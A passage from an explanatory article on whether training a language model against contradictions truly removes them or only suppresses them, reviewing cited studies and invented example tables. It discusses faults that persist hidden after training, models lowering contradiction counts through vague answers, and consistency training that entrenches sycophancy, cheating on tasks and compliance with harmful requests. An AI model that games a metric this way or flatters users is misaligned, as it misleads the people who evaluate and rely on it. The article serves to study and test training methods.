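If a model trained against contradictions produces far fewer of them on the same test, it may have become more consistent. Alternatively, the training may only have suppressed the contradictions, leaving them in place under other wordings, in other samples or inside the model. Dragonevskiy's small models were between these two cases, since their improvement carried over only partly to an unfamiliar phrase for negation.

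### Five checks on a trained model

Rewording the test is the easiest check. If the negative examples contained "I love running", the tester also looks for "I adore running", "running is my favourite hobby" and the same claim in another language. If all of these become rarer, the model has probably learned to take account of what the speaker said earlier. If only the trained wording becomes rarer, the training has mostly moved probability to other wordings. The tester also needs to measure how often the new wordings appear before training. People should read some of the replies too, because a detector can fail on unfamiliar wordings.

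The tester can also leave a whole logical relation out of training. For example, a model trained on statements and their negations can be tested on swapped comparisons or contrapositives. Success would be good evidence of a general improvement, but failure is harder to interpret because the model may have properly learned one relation without learning the others. *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) describes this kind of partial learning in transformers, the type of network used in current language models. Small transformers trained on logical formulas were 94% accurate on new ones and could combine familiar parts in new ways, but they struggled with negated operators that were missing from their training.

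Sampling many replies can reveal contradictions that don't appear in the most probable one. If a contradictory reply has a probability of 2%, a test at temperature zero will never show it, but 100 samples will include it at least once with probability $1-0.98^{100}\approx 87\%$. If $n$ samples contain no contradictions, the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about $3/n$, which is 1% for 300 samples.

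A tester with access to the model's parameters can measure the probability of a contradictory reply, even if that reply never appears in samples. The tester can also train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to detect a conflict from the model's internal activity. A third test is to change a few parameters, or train the model briefly on something unrelated, and see whether the contradictions return. If a tiny change brings them back, the training had only hidden them. Their absence after such a change is weaker evidence that they are gone, since some other change might still restore them.

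Finally, the tester should measure accuracy and the share of vague or refused answers, because a model can avoid contradictions by claiming less. For pairs of linked questions, the contradiction rate is a product:

$$\text{contradictory pairs}=\text{pairs with two definite answers}\times\text{share of those that conflict}$$

Training can lower the rate through either factor, but only a fall in the second makes the model's actual claims more consistent.

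The table shows invented results for a model tested on 1,000 pairs of questions. All figures are percentages.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory pairs, trained wording (headline rate) | 18.0 | 4.5 |
| Contradictory pairs, new wordings | 19 | 5 |
| Contradictory pairs, untrained relation | 24 | 8 |
| Contradictory pairs, sampled answers | 19 | 13 |
| Contradictory pairs, after brief unrelated training | 18 | 6 |
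| Pairs with a vague or refused answer | 10 | 70 |
| Questions answered correctly | 74 | 38 |

The headline contradiction rate fell by three quarters, and the drop carried over to new wordings and a new relation and persisted after further training. But the model fails two checks, because sampled answers still contradict each other in 13% of pairs and most pairs now include an answer that makes no definite claim. Training reduced the number of pairs with two definite answers from 900 to 300, and the share of those that conflicted fell from 20% (180 pairs) to 15% (45 pairs). On the questions it still answers, the model therefore improved by a quarter at most.

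The vague answers also weaken the results of the other three checks. A model that has learned to reply "it depends" can do so regardless of the wording or relation, so the tester should recalculate those rates using only pairs with two definite answers. The 300 pairs that remain may also be the easy ones. If only 10% of them conflicted before training, the model has become less consistent on them.

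### Evidence that a fault can survive training

Three experiments, none of them on contradictions, show that training can make an unwanted output less common without removing its source, or can create a new problem.

Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, asked whether a model can learn a text from examples that only penalise it. The experiment used Pythia-160M, a small open model, and 2,560 random passwords, each made of 16 tokens from a set of 26. Preference training taught the model to avoid these passwords in favour of other random ones after the word "regular". Roger then trained the model to produce 95% of the penalised passwords after the word "reverse". The other 5% never appeared in an example that rewarded them.

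After "reverse", the model still gave the tokens of those remaining passwords about 13% more probability than chance (4.3% each instead of 3.8%). Over 16 tokens, this makes a whole password about seven times as likely as a random guess, though far too unlikely for the model to produce it. The effect was statistically clear over eight runs, but Roger measured it at the point in training where it was largest, and it soon faded. It appeared in only some sizes of Pythia, and it depended on the two prefixes, on freezing half of the network during the preference training, and on keeping the share of never-rewarded passwords below 25%.

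The result shows that a model can retain usable information from penalised text. This matters less for contradictions than for passwords, because a contradictory reply rarely contains a secret and the model could usually have written it anyway. The risk is greater if a developer later trains the same model to write contradictions for use as negative examples, because that would be much like Roger's "reverse" training and might teach the model to reproduce other penalised claims too.

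Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined what changes inside GPT2-medium when preference training makes its language less toxic. Each layer contains thousands of small components, each with a "key" that determines when it becomes active and a "value" that makes certain words more probable. The researchers found components whose values promoted insults and swear words. They then trained the model on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, and its average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

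The toxic components remained almost unchanged. Small changes across the earlier layers had altered the network's internal state so that these components activated less often. When the researchers multiplied the keys of just seven of them by ten, toxicity rose to 0.458, with almost no effect on the model's perplexity on ordinary text. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers intervened on the model. However, a tenfold boost would presumably make a model without this training more toxic too, so the close match with the original score may be a coincidence.

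Training against contradictions should not remove a model's ability to write the sentences involved. A swear word is offensive in most settings, but "I love running" is a contradiction only if the speaker has said otherwise. Lee and colleagues found components that stay in place but are less often active. That could be the right outcome for contradictions, as long as the model avoids each sentence in every context that rules it out, including contexts the training did not cover.

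*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to training against contradictions. It studies cases in which DPO makes the better of two replies more probable relative to the worse one, while making both less probable. Suppose training lowers the probability of the better reply from 0.40 to 0.10 and that of the worse one from 0.20 to 0.001. The better reply was twice as probable as the worse one and is now 100 times as probable, so the loss is lower. But the model now writes something else about 90% of the time, up from 40%.

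The researchers trained models on a single prompt with one-word replies. When they taught OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell at one point from 0.85 to 0.01, and among the words that gained most was "Yes". Their analysis explains how this can happen. A model represents each word $z$ by a list of numbers $\mathbf{W}_z$. Apart from a shift that is the same for every word, the log-probability of a word outside the training pair changes in proportion to

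$$\mathbf{W}_z\cdot(\mathbf{W}_{\text{better}}-\mathbf{W}_{\text{worse}})$$

As a simplified illustration, suppose that the model needs only one number per word, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. The difference between the better and the worse word is $-1-(-2)=1$. Training therefore lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, and raises that of "Yes" by 1. "No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained on both. (The better word also gets a separate push upwards, which this illustration leaves out.)

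The same thing happened with whole replies. The researchers had two chatbots write pairs of replies to unsafe requests, then trained each chatbot to prefer refusals. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. For more than 70% of the requests, both replies had been refusals, so most of the training taught the chatbot to prefer one refusal to another. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose replies were least similar in the chatbot's internal representation raised the refusal rate instead. Adding likelihood training on the preferred reply also raised it, but by less.

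When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the words that became more likely were other forms of "yes", such as the same word in lower case. This suggests that, for training against contradictions, pairs of replies in which only one contradicts the context are probably less risky than pairs in which both do or neither does. As contradictions become rare, a developer who samples two replies and has a grader rank them will get more of the riskier pairs.

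Later work on the "squeezing effect" describes a related shift of probability. The closest later evidence about contradictions comes from Yoon and colleagues, who applied a penalty on negated questions. The probability removed by the penalty went mostly to useless answers, not to new contradictions.

### Looking for a sense of contradiction inside a model

A probe for contradictions would help with the check on internal signals. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) tried to find one in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. Lee started with 17 puzzles and impossibilities, such as an object that is red all over and not red at the same time. Each had three rewordings and a similar but coherent counterpart, such as an object that is red on one side and not on the other. The model had to label all 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined.

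The model chose the expected label only 55.3% of the time and called 58 of the statements paradoxes, including eight of the 17 coherent ones. Its internal activity was more informative. Just before the model began its answer, a probe on a middle layer separated coherent from incoherent statements with 79% balanced accuracy (chance is 50%). Lee always tested the probe on puzzles that were not in its training data in any wording. Classifiers that used only the statements' words or length reached at most 54%, so the probe was probably not relying on vocabulary alone.

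The study therefore shows that the model has information about coherence before it answers, but not that it uses this information. A second probe predicted the model's own verdict with 92% balanced accuracy, but Lee did not change the internal activity to see whether the verdict changed with it. The coherent statements were also all written as controls, so some difference other than coherence could have helped the probe tell them apart from the puzzles. The study also doesn't establish that the model has a single concept of impossibility. Lee found an internal feature that was active only for paradoxes, but it was active for just three of them (9%).

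A probe like this also can't detect falsehood in general, because a false statement can be coherent. And it can't find contradictions between sessions, because the two statements are never in the model's context together.

If a probe still detects a conflict after training, even a perfect probe wouldn't show whether a contradiction is now hidden or the model recognised the conflict and avoided it. To tell these apart, a tester would have to weaken the signal the probe detects and see whether contradictions become more or less common.

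### Improvements that carry over

Some training does improve consistency outside the examples it uses. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) had models answer questions and then judge their own answers in a separate query. The two can conflict. In September 2023, for example, ChatGPT correctly answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but said "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. A model that approved everything would look perfectly consistent, so on some tasks the researchers also asked for deliberately wrong answers, which the model then had to reject. On others, the model had to choose between two options in random order.

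The researchers kept only the cases where the answer and the judgement agreed, and used likelihood training to make those more probable. For Alpaca-30B, an open model from 2023, agreement rose from 60% to 93% over six kinds of task, where chance is about 50%. The improvement extended to tasks and domains outside the training data. For example, a model trained on making text more positive also became more consistent about making it more humorous. Alpaca-30B's answers improved by 16% and its judgements by 6.3%, although it was never given the correct answers. These results would pass the checks on untrained cases and on accuracy. But the method discarded the inconsistent cases instead of penalising them, so the results don't show that training on negative examples produces gains that carry over.

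Yoon and colleagues' results with an unlikelihood penalty are more direct, though mixed, evidence that they can, because the penalty's effect extended to questions from outside the source of the training data.

Consistency can also improve without an increase in vague answers. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) describes a method that corrects a model's answers as they are produced, without changing the model's parameters. The model labels a claim and its negation as true, false or unknown, and a program makes the two labels consistent. On a set of logic problems, this made both of the models tested more accurate and reduced the number of "unknown" answers that came from the model's uncertainty rather than the logic of the problem. The consistency itself proves little because the program enforces it, but the gain in accuracy suggests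 that the models could already solve some of the problems they got wrong or left undecided.

There is also reason to expect negative examples to teach a general distinction if they closely resemble the good replies. If the good reply has "12 years" and the bad one has "fifteen years", and everything else is the same, only the number can explain why one is better. If the bad reply is about something else, a model can learn to avoid it from its topic or style without checking any facts. Hamdan and Yuret trace this idea to Patrick Winston, who argued in 1970 that "near-misses" are especially useful for teaching a program a concept. Their own results on multiple-choice questions support the idea, but only by analogy.

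The argument is strongest if the same sentence appears as a good reply in one conversation and a bad one in another. A model trained on "I love running" as both can't succeed just by avoiding the sentence, so it has to use the context.

Razin and colleagues advise avoiding pairs that are too similar. In their experiments, similarity in the model's internal representations predicted trouble, but the number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other predicted little. Two refusals can mean the same thing in quite different words, and two replies can conflict even if they differ only in saying "12 years" or "fifteen years". A near-miss can therefore be safe if the model clearly represents the difference in meaning. A developer can test for this by checking that training raises the probability of the better reply, as well as the gap between the two replies' probabilities.

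### When a more consistent model makes more mistakes

Permanently removing contradictions is worthwhile only if the model doesn't settle on the wrong claims. Three studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether consistency is a good sign.

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, use the stability of a model's answer as evidence that it is correct. They put various irrelevant sentences before a question, such as one about tourists visiting a castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace, and measured how much the answers of 16 models changed. They report AUROC, which here is the chance that a correct answer was more stable than an incorrect one, with 0.5 for guessing. It was 0.917 for simple arithmetic problems and 0.823 for short factual questions, but only 0.597 for high school statistics. Stability when the unchanged question was repeated predicted correctness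 less well, with AUROCs of 0.861, 0.792 and 0.577 respectively.

Stability in this sense differs slightly from consistency. The measure compares the whole distribution of answers with and without the extra sentence, so a model that chose between two answers at random, with equal odds both times, would in principle score as perfectly stable while contradicting itself half the time. Wu and colleagues also found that models answered some questions stably but wrongly, including many of the statistics questions.

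Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) report a less encouraging result in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to produce something and then evaluate it in a separate query. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then answered the new question. The researchers compared how often the models agreed with themselves with how often they repeated mistakes from a collection of medical errors confirmed by doctors.

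The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' scores on a medical exam. Models that scored 0.3 higher on consistency, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, had about 40% higher odds of a mistake. Within a single model, however, mistakes were not clearly more common on the topics where it was more consistent.

With only ten models, some other difference between them could easily explain the link. The link also became much weaker when the researchers left out one of the 12 tests, which checks whether a model will write an answer based on incomplete reasoning and then endorse it. So the study's measure of consistency may partly reflect a model's tendency to approve its own work. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated consistency from this tendency.

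A hypothetical example shows how these two results can both be true. Two models each answer 100 questions, ten of which are designed to elicit a known mistake.

| | Less consistent model | More consistent model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a stable answer | 60 | 90 |
| Stable answers that are correct | 57 (95%) | 81 (90%) |
| Stable answers that repeat a known mistake | 3 | 9 |
| Average accuracy on the other questions | 50% | 50% |
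| Average accuracy on all questions | 77% | 86% |
| Average rate of known mistakes on the traps | 65% | 95% |

In both models, a stable answer is much more likely to be correct than an unstable one, as Wu and colleagues found. But the more consistent model makes the known mistakes more often, as Mancoridis and Hitzig found. It gets nine of the ten traps wrong every time, while the less consistent model always gets three wrong and gets the other seven wrong half the time. The more consistent model is still more accurate overall, which fits the correlation between coherence and accuracy in forecasting. A hospital might prefer the less consistent model if the traps were the dangerous cases, or if it could catch unstable answers by asking each question twice.

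Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained open models to be more consistent, which neither of the studies above did, after deliberately giving the models faults. They used seven methods, including one that trains a model to answer a question containing a misleading hint as it would without the hint. To make a model sycophantic, for example, they first trained it on conversations in which a user correctly worked out a greatest common divisor and the model confirmed the answer. The model then tended to confirm wrong answers too.

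Consistency training reduced sycophancy in 25% of 174 runs and increased it in most of the others. But it reduced cheating to score well on a task in 63% of runs, and a general tendency towards harmful behaviour in 72%. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training disrupts cheating because it takes many forms, while agreeing with the user is a simple habit that stays the same in every context.

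The rise in sycophancy is odd, because Pres and colleagues treat sycophancy as a kind of inconsistency. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that two of the same methods made ordinary models less sycophantic without lowering their scores on a test of general knowledge. Africa and Mani's explanation is that training teaches a model to answer questions with hints the way it answers them without hints. This helps ordinary models, which usually answer well without hints, but it also spreads any fault already present in those answers.

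That explanation isn't complete. In their own example, the question without the hint asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, so the model has no opinion to agree with. But they also found that the sycophantic models' replies followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, which might appear even in answers to such questions. The starting model clearly matters too, since sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 percentage points in Llama models without instruction training but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions.

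The same reasoning applies to the less consistent model in the invented example. Suppose it makes the mistake slightly more often than not on its seven unstable traps. Training it only to agree with itself would make the mistake more frequent until it happened every time. The model would then contradict itself less and pass the checks on rewording and sampling, because its answers would have become consistent. Only the accuracy check would show that it had got worse.

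For this reason, Africa and Mani recommend correcting faults such as sycophancy before consistency training and testing for harmful behaviour again afterwards. In their experiments, the average score for compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score increased in 489 of 494 runs, although none of the methods was meant to change it.
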